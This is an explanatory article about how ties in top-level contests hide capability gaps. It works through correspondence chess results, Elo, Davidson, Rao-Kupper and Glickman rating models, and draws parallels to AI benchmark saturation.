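# Measuring the capability gap between superhuman systems when most contests end in ties

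## What is a capability gap, and how do ties hide it?

A capability gap is the difference in ability between two systems at a given task, such as playing chess or solving mathematics problems. People usually measure it by having the two systems compete or take the same test, then comparing the results. This works when the results differ. When both systems are very strong, most contests end in ties and both systems get nearly every test question right, so the comparison gives little information about the gap. Correspondence chess, whose players may have weeks for a single move, is an extreme example.

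The final of the 33rd World Correspondence Chess Championship ran from November 2022 to 11 August 2025. The organiser, the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), lets players consult chess engines, programs that have long outplayed every human. Each of the seventeen players met the other sixteen once, for a total of 136 games. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) states that 126 games were drawn and that the only 10 wins followed from the sudden death of one competitor, the former world champion Aleksandr Dronov. Dronov had already drawn six games, according to *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion*. The ten opponents whose games with him were still in progress in December 2023 each gained a full point and shared the title with 8½ points out of 16. The six who had already drawn with him were also unbeaten, but they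 finished half a point behind because they had only a draw against him.

Observers had half expected this. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum thread that Uski (2023) opened during the event, the count stood at 55 draws by late November 2023. Another poster guessed that the only win, if there was one, would come from somebody miscopying an engine's move. The guess was reasonable, because Jon Edwards won the previous championship with just two more wins than losses, and he admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) that one of his wins came from a clerical error.

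Top-level correspondence chess used to produce more decisive games. Hans Berliner won the 5th championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. As late as 2011, when the 24th final ended, Marjan Šemrl took the title with six wins and ten draws, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. Glickman's *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) now puts the share of draws between top-rated ICCF players at about 95%. It names engines as a primary cause, because neither side can get a meaningful advantage when both make near-optimal moves. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* for 2026 puts the 34th final at 54% complete in August of that year, with every finished game a draw.

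### Score, rating and ability

Three measures describe any series of contests. The *score* is the average points per contest, counting a win as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0. The *draw rate*, written *d*, is the share of contests that end in a tie. The *win-to-loss ratio* is the stronger side's wins divided by its losses. In the 33rd final, each joint champion had a score of 0.53 and a draw rate of 15 in 16.

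Chess organisations turn scores into ratings, mostly with a method that Arpad Elo devised around 1960. Its core is a formula for the score that one player should expect against another. If D is the first player's rating minus the second's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For example, two of the joint champions, Tansel Turgut and Javier Ros Padilla, had ratings 185 points apart. The ICCF record of one of Turgut's games in the final lists him at 2589, and the record of Ros Padilla's draw with Olaf Hesse lists Ros Padilla at 2404. Turgut's expected score per game against Ros Padilla is therefore 1 / (1 + 10^(−185/400)), or about 0.74, which is about 74 points from a hundred games. The formula doesn't specify the mix of wins, draws and losses, so those points could come from 74 wins and 26 losses or from 48 wins and 52 draws.

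Turgut and Ros Padilla drew their game, which means little by itself, but they also finished with identical totals against the same field. Against an opponent rated 2500, the formula gives Turgut an expected score of 0.63 per game and Ros Padilla 0.37, a difference of about four points over fifteen games. The results of the final fit two explanations. The ratings may have exaggerated the gap between them, or the gap may have been real and helped Turgut collect points from weaker opponents for years, but no longer produced points against this field.

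Ratings are relative. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. The developers of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, stress that a rating needs an anchor, a player whose rating is fixed in advance, and that ratings from groups with different anchors are not comparable. Some rating lists have put a version of Stockfish above 4000, but subtracting Turgut's 2589 from that number would not measure the gap between them. Even within one group, rating differences depend on conditions such as how long the players have to think and which opening positions they start from.

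Ability is supposed to belong to the player or system itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition: a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because the definition is meant to cover machines, which may not try in the ordinary sense. This definition distinguishes ability (or competence) from its display on a particular occasion (performance). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly concludes that passing a single test does not establish a capacity, nor does failing it prove the capacity is absent.

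Dronov's ten losses illustrate the distinction clearly. In one of them, Hesse, rated 2441, beat Dronov, whose rating the ICCF record gives as 2651. Anyone who estimated the players' relative ability from that result alone would wrongly conclude that Hesse was stronger. Ratings average over many games, which removes much of this noise, but a long run of draws averages to one half, whatever the players' abilities.

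### Why two systems may tie

Two systems may tie because they are equally able, which at least partly explains the ties in the 33rd final. Uski joked that the event consisted of "17 SF versions playing" (SF is the chess engine Stockfish), and seventeen people who consult much the same engine play alike in some respects.

They may also tie because the task has a best achievable result and both reach it. For example, a noughts and crosses player who makes no mistakes cannot lose, so two such players always tie. Chess between strong engines is increasingly similar. Stockfish's developers say that top engines of similar strength draw nearly 100% of their games from the normal starting position or any other balanced one, and they expect the draw rate from these positions to keep rising towards 100% as engines improve. A side that understands the position much better than its opponent still can't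 win if the opponent understands it well enough to hold the draw.

Two systems may also tie because the test is too easy or too short to separate them. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives an example of an ability with a natural scale, the size of the largest maze that a system can reliably solve. Suppose one system can manage mazes of up to 20 squares a side and another can manage up to 200. If the largest maze on the test has 10 squares a side, both get full marks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same point about AI models in general, that a really good model and an extremely good one will both score 100% on such a test.

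A short test can miss a capability gap even when the task is hard enough to reveal one. A chess player might never lose to a certain opponent but have only a 2% chance of winning each game, independently of the others. In a sixteen-game match, the length of a championship final, the chance that every game is drawn is 0.98 to the sixteenth power, or about 72%. The match would therefore usually end level despite the player's entirely one-sided advantage.

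These explanations call for different remedies. More contests will help if the test was too short, and harder questions will help if it was too easy. But if both sides already achieve the best possible result from the given starting position, every repeat of the contest will also end in a tie.

A tie does not show whether two players are equally capable. A printed card that lists a correct reply to every position can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and so can a chess grandmaster who speaks five languages. If the two play a thousand games, they will tie them all. The score will be exactly 0.5, the draw rate will be 1, and the win-to-loss ratio will be undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Two identical cards would produce the same record. An observer who sees only the results cannot tell whether the players are equals or one is vastly more able at everything except this game.

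The term "capability gap" has no meaning until somebody names the capability. The card and the grandmaster are equally good at noughts and crosses, so their tie is an accurate measurement if the capability is skill at that game against a perfect opponent. If it is skill at board games, they are far apart and the test was much too easy. Most people who compare strong systems want to know about something broader than the contest in front of them, so they need evidence from other contests too. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) develops one way of using such evidence, which estimates each ability separately from a system's pattern of successes and failures across tasks that make different demands. In that analysis, systems with similar overall performance turn out to have very different levels of particular abilities.

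### Two quantities that are easy to confuse

The score measures how often the stronger side gains a point on the weaker across all contests, including ties. So does the *Elo gap*, which is the rating difference found by running the expected-score formula backwards from the score. When a few contests do have a winner, the win-to-loss ratio measures how lopsided those decisive contests are.

Stockfish's developers give the example of a 100-game match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which they call a convincing win that nevertheless results in a small Elo difference. The table compares this match with two invented ones.

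| Match | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Elo gap | Win-to-loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's example | 19 | 79 | 2 | 0.585 | 60 | 9.5 |
| Same score, no draws | 117 | 0 | 83 | 0.585 | 60 | 1.4 |
| Same wins and losses, more draws | 19 | 979 | 2 | 0.509 | 6 | 9.5 |

The Elo gap is 60 points both in the match without draws, where the winner loses two games in every five, and in Stockfish's example, where the winner hardly ever loses. Adding 900 draws to Stockfish's example cuts the gap to a tenth of its size, although the decisive games are as one-sided as before.

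A short formula connects the quantities. If *r* is the win-to-loss ratio, then

score = ½ + ½ × (1 − d) × (r − 1) / (r + 1).

The last factor depends only on how lopsided the decisive contests are, and it cannot exceed 1. The factor (1 − d) is the share of contests that are decisive, and it scales down the rest of the product. At the 95% draw rate that Glickman reports for top correspondence players, a player who won every decisive game would still score only 0.525, which corresponds to an Elo gap of 17 points. The formula gives Turgut an expected score of 0.74 against Ros Padilla, which is possible only if at least about half the games are decisive. The old ratings therefore predicted scores at the top of correspondence chess that were impossible at that draw rate. In 2023, the ICCF replaced its Elo-based system with one designed by Glickman that allows for this.

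The win-to-loss ratio is not necessarily a truer measure of the gap than the score. Anyone who wants to know how many points a stronger engine will earn needs the score. When nearly every contest ends in a tie, the ratio also depends on very few games, so a handful of odd results can badly distort it. Each joint champion of the 33rd final finished with one win and no losses, which is as lopsided as a record can be but contains no information about chess.

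The question has become pressing for AI because several leading systems now reach the top of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, that once separated them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models are close to the highest result observed on it and are statistically indistinguishable from one another. Benchmarks can saturate quickly because a test can compare models only while they are neither too bad nor too good for it, and Epoch AI points out models now improve so fast that they spend very little time in that range.

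## How do rating models treat a tie?

The Elo formula turns a score into a rating gap but does not give the probability of a draw. Statisticians have built several models that do, and these models handle draws so differently that the same results can put two players either 6 or 120 rating points apart.

### The model without ties

Most of these models extend the Bradley-Terry model, which allows only wins and losses. Each player has a *strength*, which is a positive number. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

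probability that A beats B = a / (a + b).

In the Bradley-Terry model, only the ratio of the players' strengths matters, just as only differences matter in Elo ratings. A player who is twice as strong as an opponent wins two games in three. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

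Chess ratings put strengths on a logarithmic scale. The rating difference between A and B is 400 × log₁₀(a/b), so a strength ratio of 2 equals a difference of about 120 points and a ratio of 10 equals 400. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives Elo's formula for the expected score.

Statisticians usually estimate strengths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that would have made the observed results most probable. For two players, the strength ratio equals the ratio of their wins, so 20 wins and 10 losses give a ratio of 2. For a larger group, a computer adjusts all the strengths until every player's expected number of wins matches the actual number. The method fails for perfect records because, as Newman shows, it gives infinite strength to a player who wins every game and zero strength to a player who loses every game.

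### Counting a tie as half a win

Anyone who applies this model to chess has to decide how to handle draws. *Alternative ranking measures to predict international football results* (Macrì Demartino, Egidi and Torelli, 2024) lists four common methods: give both sides a win, give each side half a win, leave the draw out, or pick a winner at random.

How draws are counted makes a large difference to the rating gap. Stockfish's developers use the example of a 100-game match with 19 wins, 79 draws and 2 losses. Counting each draw as a win for both sides gives totals of 98 and 81, a gap of 33 points. Counting it as half a win for each side gives 58.5 and 41.5, a gap of 60 points. Leaving out the draws gives 19 and 2, a gap of 391 points. Picking a random winner for each draw would give a gap of about 60 points on average, with some extra noise.

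Elo's system uses half-wins. After each game, a player's rating changes by

K × (score − expected score),

where K is a constant that sets the size of the step. Elo did not specify how often two players should draw, and the update works without that information. But it is possible to work backwards from the update to the probabilities that would justify it.

Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, does this in two steps. In games without draws, the Elo update is a standard way of approaching the maximum-likelihood strengths, with one small step after each game. Szczecinski then asks which win, draw and loss probabilities would make the same thing true when draws are possible. The three probabilities must add up to 1 at every rating gap, and this leaves only one solution. If E is the expected score, then

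- win = E²
- draw = 2E(1 − E)
- loss = (1 − E)².

*Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019) had already shown that these formulas fit the update. The 2026 paper adds that the solution exists only if the scores for a loss, a draw and a win are evenly spaced. If a draw earned a third as much as a win, as it does in most football leagues, no set of probabilities would match the update exactly.

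Edwards (2025) points out in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* that the same formulas would result if every game consisted of two hidden contests that cannot end in a tie. A player who wins both contests wins the game, and if each player wins one, the game is a draw.

The ratings of the joint correspondence champions, Tansel Turgut and Javier Ros Padilla, predicted a score of 0.74 for Turgut. Under the hidden model, Turgut should win about 55 of a hundred games, draw 38 and lose 7. The model's flaw is that two equal players, who each have an E of ½, should always draw exactly half their games. The draw rate among top correspondence players is about 95%. In the English Premier League, whose football results Szczecinski and Djebbi used as a test, it was about 25% over ten seasons.

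In that test, the hidden model predicted match results particularly poorly. The predictions were much better when Szczecinski and Djebbi kept the Elo ratings but calculated the chances of a win, draw and loss with a formula in which equal teams draw a third of their matches. Elo ratings can thus be useful even though the model behind them has the wrong draw rate. Szczecinski recommends in general using one model to calculate the ratings and another, fitted to the data, to predict results, and also warns that the mismatch in draw rates matters more when equals draw more than half their games, as strong chess players do.

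### Two models that include ties

Rao and Kupper published a model with explicit ties in 1967, and Davidson published another in 1970. Each model adds one number, the tie parameter, which can be adjusted to fit the draw rate. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets out both derivations.

Rao and Kupper had in mind a judge who compares two products. What the judge perceives is the true difference plus some random error. In the Bradley-Terry model, the judge always prefers the product that seems better, however slight the difference. Rao and Kupper added a threshold of perception, below which the judge declares a tie. In chess, one can think of the threshold as the advantage that a side needs in order to force a win. Their formulas are

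- A wins = a / (a + θb)
- B wins = b / (b + θa)
- tie = (θ² − 1)ab / [(a + θb)(b + θa)].

The tie parameter θ (theta) is at least 1 and increases with the threshold. When θ is 1, ties never occur and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. When θ is larger, each side's chance of winning is the same as it would be in a game without ties against an opponent θ times as strong as the real one. Equal players tie in a share (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) of their games, so a 95% draw rate requires a θ of 39. Each player then wins as often as it would in a game without draws against an opponent rated 636 points higher.

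Davidson started from a rule about ratios. Under the "choice axiom" of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, A's chance of winning divided by B's should equal a/b, whatever else might happen. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. Davidson kept it and added a second requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

tie = ν × √(A wins × B wins).

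Here ν (nu) is the tie parameter. By the choice axiom, B's chance of winning is b/a times A's. Substituting this into the tie formula, and making the three probabilities add up to 1, gives

- A wins = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))
- B wins = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))
- tie = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)).

Equal players tie in a share ν/(2 + ν) of their games, so a 95% draw rate requires a ν of 38. Some papers, including those by Newman and by Chen and colleagues, write 2ν in place of ν, which makes the tie parameter 19. Newman points out that this parameter equals the odds of a tie between equal players, here 19 to 1.

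Elo counts a tie as half a win. Szczecinski and Djebbi show that, apart from a change of scale, this is equivalent to using Davidson's model with the tie parameter ν set to 2, which means equally strong players tie half the time. No value of the threshold in Rao and Kupper's model reproduces Elo. Both Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's use the same tie parameter for every pair of players, although stronger players may tie more often.

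### Six points or 120?

Suppose equally strong players draw 95% of their games, and one player is twice as strong as another in Davidson's sense. With a = 2, b = 1 and ν = 38, the denominator is 2 + 1 + 38√2, or about 56.7. The stronger player wins 2/56.7 of the games, or 3.5%, and loses 1/56.7, or 1.8%. The other 94.7% are draws.

The stronger player wins 3.5% of games and ties 94.7%, so its score is 3.5% plus half of 94.7%, or about 50.9%. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a gap of 6 points. But the player's win-to-loss ratio is 2, which corresponds to a gap of 120 points on Davidson's scale.

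Both numbers are correct. The 6-point Elo gap measures how many more points the stronger player should score, which is less than two over a hundred games. A tournament organiser who expected the two-to-one margin of a 120-point Elo gap would be badly wrong.

The 120-point gap measures how often the stronger player would win if draws didn't count. Chess players in the early nineteenth century often treated draws this way. Edwards mentions the 1834 matches between Louis de la Bourdonnais and Alexander McDonnell, who replayed drawn games. If the two players in the example did the same, the stronger one would win two encounters in three, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a 120-point gap, and each encounter would take about nineteen games on average.

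Szczecinski derives a conversion between the two scales. For players of nearly equal strength, the Elo gap is the Davidson gap divided by 1 + ν/2. When ν is 38, the divisor is 20, so a Davidson gap of 120 is an Elo gap of 6. Equivalently, the Elo gap is the Davidson gap multiplied by the share of games between equals that are decisive, which is 5% here.

The Rao-Kupper model gives a different gap, 62 points. Its two adjustable quantities, the strength ratio and θ, can reproduce the example's win, draw and loss percentages exactly, but the strength ratio has to be about 1.43 instead of 2. The table shows how the three scales diverge as draws become more common, for a player who always wins twice as many games as the opponent.

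| Draw rate between equals | Elo gap | Rao-Kupper gap | Davidson gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 50% | 60 | 80 | 120 |
| 95% | 6 | 62 | 120 |

A 60-point gap between two players therefore means little without the name of the rating model. At a 95% draw rate, the example's gap is about 120 points on Davidson's scale, 60 on Rao and Kupper's and 6 on Elo's.

### Where the predictions part

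Both models can fit any record between two players that includes wins, draws and losses, so such a record cannot be used to tell which model is right. Results from a wider range of players are more informative. The table uses a hypothetical ladder of players in which each has the example's results against the next one down (3.5% wins, 94.7% draws and 1.8% losses). It gives each model's predictions for players further apart on the ladder, with the tie parameters held fixed.

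| Steps apart | Model | Stronger wins | Draw | Weaker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 3.5% | 94.7% | 1.8% |
| 10 | Davidson | 45.7% | 54.3% | 0.04% |
| 10 | Rao-Kupper | 47.3% | 52.6% | 0.07% |
| 20 | Davidson | 96.4% | 3.6% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | Rao-Kupper | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0.002% |

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models predict almost the same shares of wins and draws, even for players ten steps apart. They differ mainly in how often the weaker player wins, which at twenty steps is about one game in 48,000 under Rao-Kupper and one in 1.1 million under Davidson. This is because, as the gap grows, the number of draws for each win by the weaker player levels off at θ² − 1, or about 1,500, under Rao-Kupper but keeps increasing under Davidson. Nobody could play enough games between such badly matched opponents to check which model is right, so for very strong players the choice between them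 is mostly a choice of scale.

The Elo gap between distant players on the ladder is larger than the sum of the gaps between neighbours. Neighbours are 6 points apart, so ten steps add up to about 61 points, which corresponds to a score of 59% for the stronger player. Under Davidson's model, the stronger of two players ten steps apart would score 73%, which corresponds to an Elo gap of 171 points. The draw rate falls from 95% to 54% as the players get further apart, so the score reflects more of the real difference between them. Dividing by 20 therefore works only for small gaps.

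### Should draws affect the estimate?

In Davidson's model, the estimated strength ratio in a match between two players is wins divided by losses. Draws affect only the tie parameter. The statistician H. A. David questioned this assumption, and Edwards develops the objection.

Edwards compares two matches that both end 48–24 on points. In one, the winner has 48 wins and 24 losses, and the estimated strength ratio is 2. In the other, the winner has 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws, and the estimated ratio is 4. Edwards finds it undesirable for the same score to give such different ratios. Intuitively, many draws suggest that two players are close in strength.

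Draws are reasonable evidence that two players are equal when draws between equals are rare, but much weaker evidence when draws are the normal result. In the 95% example, doubling one player's strength lowers the draw rate only from 95% to 94.7%, so a long series of draws is almost as likely between these unequal players as between equal ones.

Edwards first tried to repair Davidson's model by requiring the strength ratio to equal the ratio of expected scores, so that draws count. But in a tournament where everyone plays everyone else equally often, the fitted strengths could then put players in a different order from their scores. To avoid this, Edwards estimates the strengths first, counting draws as half-wins, and then estimates the tie parameter with the strengths held fixed. In the running example, this procedure gives the 6-point gap.

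The dispute is partly about how to define "strength", which no experiment can settle. But the two approaches also make different predictions about players who have not met. In Davidson's model, win-to-loss ratios multiply. If A beats B twice as often as B beats A, and B does the same to C, then A beats C four times as often as C beats A. In Edwards's approach, the ratios of expected scores multiply. Edwards notes that one could check these rules against data. The check would work best with players far apart on the ladder. For players ten steps apart, Davidson's model predicts a score of 73% and Edwards's approach predicts 59%. For players only two steps apart, the predictions differ by about a tenth of a percentage point.

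### Leaving ties out

If the goal is to measure the win-to-loss ratio, discarding the draws and applying Bradley-Terry to the decisive games may seem simpler. Chess programmers have considered this. In a forum thread titled *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Blass (2021) suggested treating a draw as an unfinished contest that the engines continue with another game. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, replied that such ratings were already called "WILO", from wins and losses.

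When engines get more time to think, they draw more games and the Elo gaps between them shrink. Kaufman thought the main advantage of rating engines only on wins and losses was that it avoids this contraction, and that the gaps might even grow. Ed Schröder then recalculated an engine rating list without its draws. On that list, Stockfish 12 was 286 points ahead of Stockfish 11, and the first version of Komodo to use a neural network to judge positions was 350 points ahead of Komodo 14. Kaufman remarked that leaving out draws made progress look more dramatic, especially in slower games.

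Discarding ties may leave few games to rate. Kaufman raised this concern about games that last several hours on powerful computers. Even with 1,203 decisive games, the top engine on Schröder's list, Stockfish 13, had a stated rating error of 51 points. It won 1,157 of those games and lost only 46, and an estimate of such a lopsided ratio depends heavily on the number of losses.

Discarding draws can fail badly, as it does for the 33rd correspondence championship, where only 10 of the 136 games remain and Aleksandr Dronov lost all of them. Bradley-Terry would give Dronov zero strength, put the ten joint champions infinitely far ahead of him, and have no games from which to rate the other six players. Newman describes a standard remedy for infinite strengths: give every player one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. The ratings would then be finite, but the imaginary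 games would outnumber the 10 real games that remain.

How useful draws are depends on the number of players. With two players, Davidson's model estimates the strength ratio from wins and losses alone, so discarding the draws doesn't change the estimate. In a larger group, draws also show how players performed against common opponents. Rao and Kupper objected that a model without ties was "not making full use of the information contained in the no-preference class".

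Evidence from language model training also supports the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas, which allow ties. Developers who train language models on pairs of answers, one better than the other, often discard pairs of similar quality. Chen and colleagues put such pairs back into the training data for translation and summarisation. The results got worse with a training method based on Bradley-Terry, which requires a winner for every pair, but not when they labelled the pairs as ties and used Rao-Kupper or Davidson instead. The experiment tested training rather than rating, but it suggests that the harm came from forcing a winner onto ties rather than from including them.

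Discarding draws can also change who comes first. Suppose that three players, Ada, Ben and Cleo, play 100 games in each pairing:

| Pairing | First player wins | Draws | Second player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada–Ben | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ada–Cleo | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| Ben–Cleo | 4 | 95 | 1 |

Ada scores 102.5 points, Ben 101.5 and Cleo 96. If draws count as half-wins, Ada's rating is about 2 points higher than Ben's. Under Davidson's model, it is about 37 points higher. If draws are left out, Ada's strength is twice Cleo's and Ben's is four times Cleo's, so Ben's rating is 120 points higher than Ada's.

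Davidson's model agrees with the scores here because, when fitted to several players, it counts each player's results as wins plus half of the draws, which is the score. Davidson proved that if everyone plays everyone else equally often, the fitted strengths always follow the order of the scores. Edwards reports that the Rao-Kupper model does not guarantee this. Bradley-Terry on decisive games does not either, because it rewards a good ratio of wins to losses even when a player has very few decisive games.

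Ben's lead in the version without draws depends on five decisive games against Cleo, and his hundred draws with Ada have no effect on it. If Ben had lost one of the 95 games he drew with Cleo, his win-to-loss ratio against her would have fallen from 4 to 2, and his 120-point lead over Ada would have disappeared.

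## What if stronger players tie more often?

Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's model each use one tie parameter for all players, so they predict that two equally skilled beginners will draw as often as two equally skilled world champions. In chess, however, the draw rate depends on skill. According to Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026), elite grandmasters draw more than 70% of their games at the board, and Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 games of their 2018 world championship match.

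Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, found that draws became more likely as the average rating of the two players rose, even with the rating difference held constant. The pattern was clearest among the highest-rated players. The data were 19,453 games from international tournaments between 1995 and 2007, all between players rated within 200 points of each other. Holding the rating difference constant matters because strong players might also draw more simply because they usually meet opponents close to their own level.

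### How a fixed draw rate distorts ratings

With a fixed tie parameter, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score the same whether the two are rated around 1500 or around 2500. If strong players tie more often than the formula predicts, the better of two strong players will usually score less than expected and lose rating points without playing worse.

Stronger players tied more often in correspondence chess. By 2021, the ICCF was using Elo's formula with 640 in place of 400, which lowers the stronger player's expected score, but not by enough. *Congress proposal 2021-031 Alteration to Appendix 1* (Gray, 2021) compared the formula's predictions with games from 2015 to 2018 in which one player was rated above 2450. In 1,585 of these games, the players were about 100 points apart. The formula predicted that the higher-rated players would win about 282 more games than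 they lost, but they won only 94 more.

Over a larger set of 20,075 games, the formula overestimated the margin by 1,521 wins. The higher-rated player lost 5 points for each missing win, so Gray put the total undeserved loss at 7,605 points. The number of players rated above 2600 fell from 80 in 2005 to 20 in 2019, even as engines improved everyone's play. Players had an incentive to enter tournaments above their own rating, where a draw was worth more than it should have been.

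Gray proposed doubling the constant to 1280 for games between players rated above 2400, with a gradual transition below that level. In the comments on Gray's proposal, Austin Lockwood, the ICCF's services director, reported that Glickman had reviewed the formula and found it predicted results very slightly better for elite players but worse for ordinary ones. In *Congress proposal 2021-033 Develop a Bespoke Rating System for ICCF*, Lockwood (2021) instead called for a new system with all its parameters chosen to fit past results as well as possible. The ICCF commissioned Glickman to design it.

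### A tie parameter that grows with strength

Glickman's model keeps the structure of Davidson's but lets the tie parameter depend on how strong the two players are. It measures strength on a logarithmic scale, where 0 corresponds to a rating of 1500 and each unit is worth about 174 rating points. If White's strength is *x*, Black's is *y* and their average is *m*, then

- White wins = exp(x + (α₀ + α₁m)/4) / T
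- Black wins = exp(y − (α₀ + α₁m)/4) / T
- draw = exp(β₀ + (1 + β₁)m) / T.

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and T is the sum of the three numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The parameter β₀ (beta zero) sets the draw rate between equal players rated 1500, and β₁ sets how quickly draws become more common as the players get stronger. The formulas amount to Davidson's model with a tie parameter ν of exp(β₀ + β₁m), so ν is the same for every pair when β₁ is zero and grows exponentially with the pair's average strength when β₁ is positive.

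The α parameters do the same for the advantage of moving first. α₀ is White's advantage at a rating of 1500, and α₁ lets that advantage grow with the level of play, since stronger players may be better at turning a small advantage into a win.

As in Davidson's model, the tie parameter does not affect the ratio of wins to losses. The level of play affects only White's advantage and how many games are decisive.

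Glickman tested the model on 24,888 games from the US Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019, which attract players of very different strengths. The full model fitted the results much better than a version with a fixed draw rate. It scored 43,821, against 44,553 for the fixed-rate version, on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better and a difference of more than two or three is meaningful.

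The effect was modest. With Glickman's estimate of 0.120 for β₁, two equal players draw about 24% of their games at 1500 and 28% at about 1850, ignoring White's advantage. (The paper prints 0.489 for the second case, but its formula gives 0.284.) White won an estimated 54.5% of decisive games between equal players at 1500 and 55.4% at 1850. The evidence that White's advantage grows with rating is weaker, because the 95% interval for α₁ runs from 0.000 to 0.074.

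### The best fit and the system that the ICCF adopted

The effect is much larger in correspondence chess. Glickman fitted the model to 392,658 ICCF games played by 8,976 players from 2016 to 2022. The fitted probability of a draw was 0.416 between two players rated 1500 and 0.950 between two rated 2500. If White's advantage is ignored, these figures imply a β₁ of about 0.57, nearly five times the US Open estimate.

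At those draw rates, the same difference in strength has very different effects on the score. Suppose one player is 100 points stronger than another on the model's scale, and so wins about 1.8 games for every game it loses to that opponent. If their ratings average 1500, the stronger player should score 58%, which corresponds to an Elo gap of 58 points. If they average 2500, the expected score is 50.7%, a gap of 5 points.

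The ICCF didn't adopt the best-fitting version because it put many top players above 3000 and changed ratings too little after draws between them.

Ratings could climb so high because, under these formulas, a small increase in an already high draw rate raises the rating a lot. With the best-fitting parameters, equal players who draw 95% of their games are rated 2500, and those who draw 99% are rated about 3000.

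Draws had little effect because a 2500-rated player should score 0.509 per game against a 2400-rated one, and a draw is only 0.009 below that. A draw would hardly change the player's rating, whether the opponent was rated 2400 or 2500.

The ICCF instead adopted parameters that imply a draw rate of 60% between two players rated 1500 and 80% between two rated 2500. In a footnote to its rating algorithm, ICCF (2025) acknowledges that top players draw more than 80% of their games. It says it used a lower figure because some high-rated players may draw less often than others, and because a lower assumed draw rate makes rating changes depend more on the opponent's rating. With these parameters, the 2500-rated player is expected to score 0.530 against the 2400-rated one, so a draw falls 0.030 short, about three and a half times the shortfall under the best fit.

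The adopted parameters predict draws less accurately than the best-fitting ones. They imply that two players rated 2500 will have a decisive game one time in five, whereas the best fit implies one time in twenty. Lockwood's original plan was to use the best fit and also to keep old and new titles comparable, but the two aims conflicted.

Players had expressed similar priorities. *Essential elements of a rating system for correspondence chess* (Staroske, Doren and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 882 players, conducted in several rounds. They wanted stable ratings and continuity with historical titles, and cared little whether a rating of 3000 was possible. An earlier working group had also put stability first. ICCF (2018) rejected the standard Glicko system, an earlier Glickman design that tracks how uncertain each rating is, because it made ratings too volatile. The new system extends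 Glicko but limits how much the uncertainty can grow between rating periods.

The adopted draw rates are too low, but they produce margins close to the actual ones in many of the games Gray analysed. The table shows wins minus losses for the higher-rated players. The last column applies the adopted parameters to Gray's games, assuming the two players' ratings average 2450.

| Rating gap | Games | Actual margin | Old formula | Adopted parameters |
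|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,362 | 56 | 157 | 52 |
| 60 | 2,780 | 90 | 299 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,585 | 94 | 282 | 95 |
| 140 | 895 | 82 | 221 | 76 |
| 200 | 396 | 97 | 137 | 48 |

The adopted parameters predict the margin well up to a gap of 140 points, but at 200 points they predict only half the actual margin. The comparison is also limited because the players' ratings came from the old system, and the new one would have rated them differently.

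A model can predict the correct margin and still get the win-to-loss ratio wrong. For a 100-point gap, the adopted parameters predict about 14 wins and 8 losses in a hundred games, a margin of 6. Seven wins and one loss would give the same margin and the same Elo gap, but a win-to-loss ratio of 7 instead of 1.8. If the assumed draw rate is too low, the predicted scores can therefore be about right while the stronger player looks much less dominant in decisive games than it is.

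ICCF (2026) keeps the system in its current rules. Lockwood told the Harvard Gazette that the system seemed to be performing well and that the organisation had received few complaints. That is good evidence that players accept it, but weak evidence that its ratings are accurate.

### When both players gain from a draw

If stronger players draw more often, a draw is evidence that the players are strong. In Glickman's model, a draw between two players with equal ratings is more probable if both are stronger than their ratings suggest, so both ratings should go up.

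Ratings change much as in Elo's system, except that a draw counts as (1 + β₁)/2 of a win instead of one half. The best-fitting β₁ is 0.57, so a draw counts as 0.785 of a win.

With the best-fitting parameters, even the higher-rated player would gain points from a draw if the opponent were rated less than about 225 points lower. With the adopted parameters, the limit would be about 60 points. The players Staroske and colleagues surveyed thought a rating system would be worse if both players gained from a draw, or if the higher-rated one did.

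These gains don't necessarily cause rating inflation, because decisive games lower the players' combined rating. A decisive result suggests that both players are weaker than their ratings imply, so the winner gains less than the loser loses. If equal players draw as often as the model predicts, the gains and losses cancel out on average. If they draw more often, their combined rating drifts upwards at a rate proportional to β₁ × (actual draw rate − predicted draw rate).

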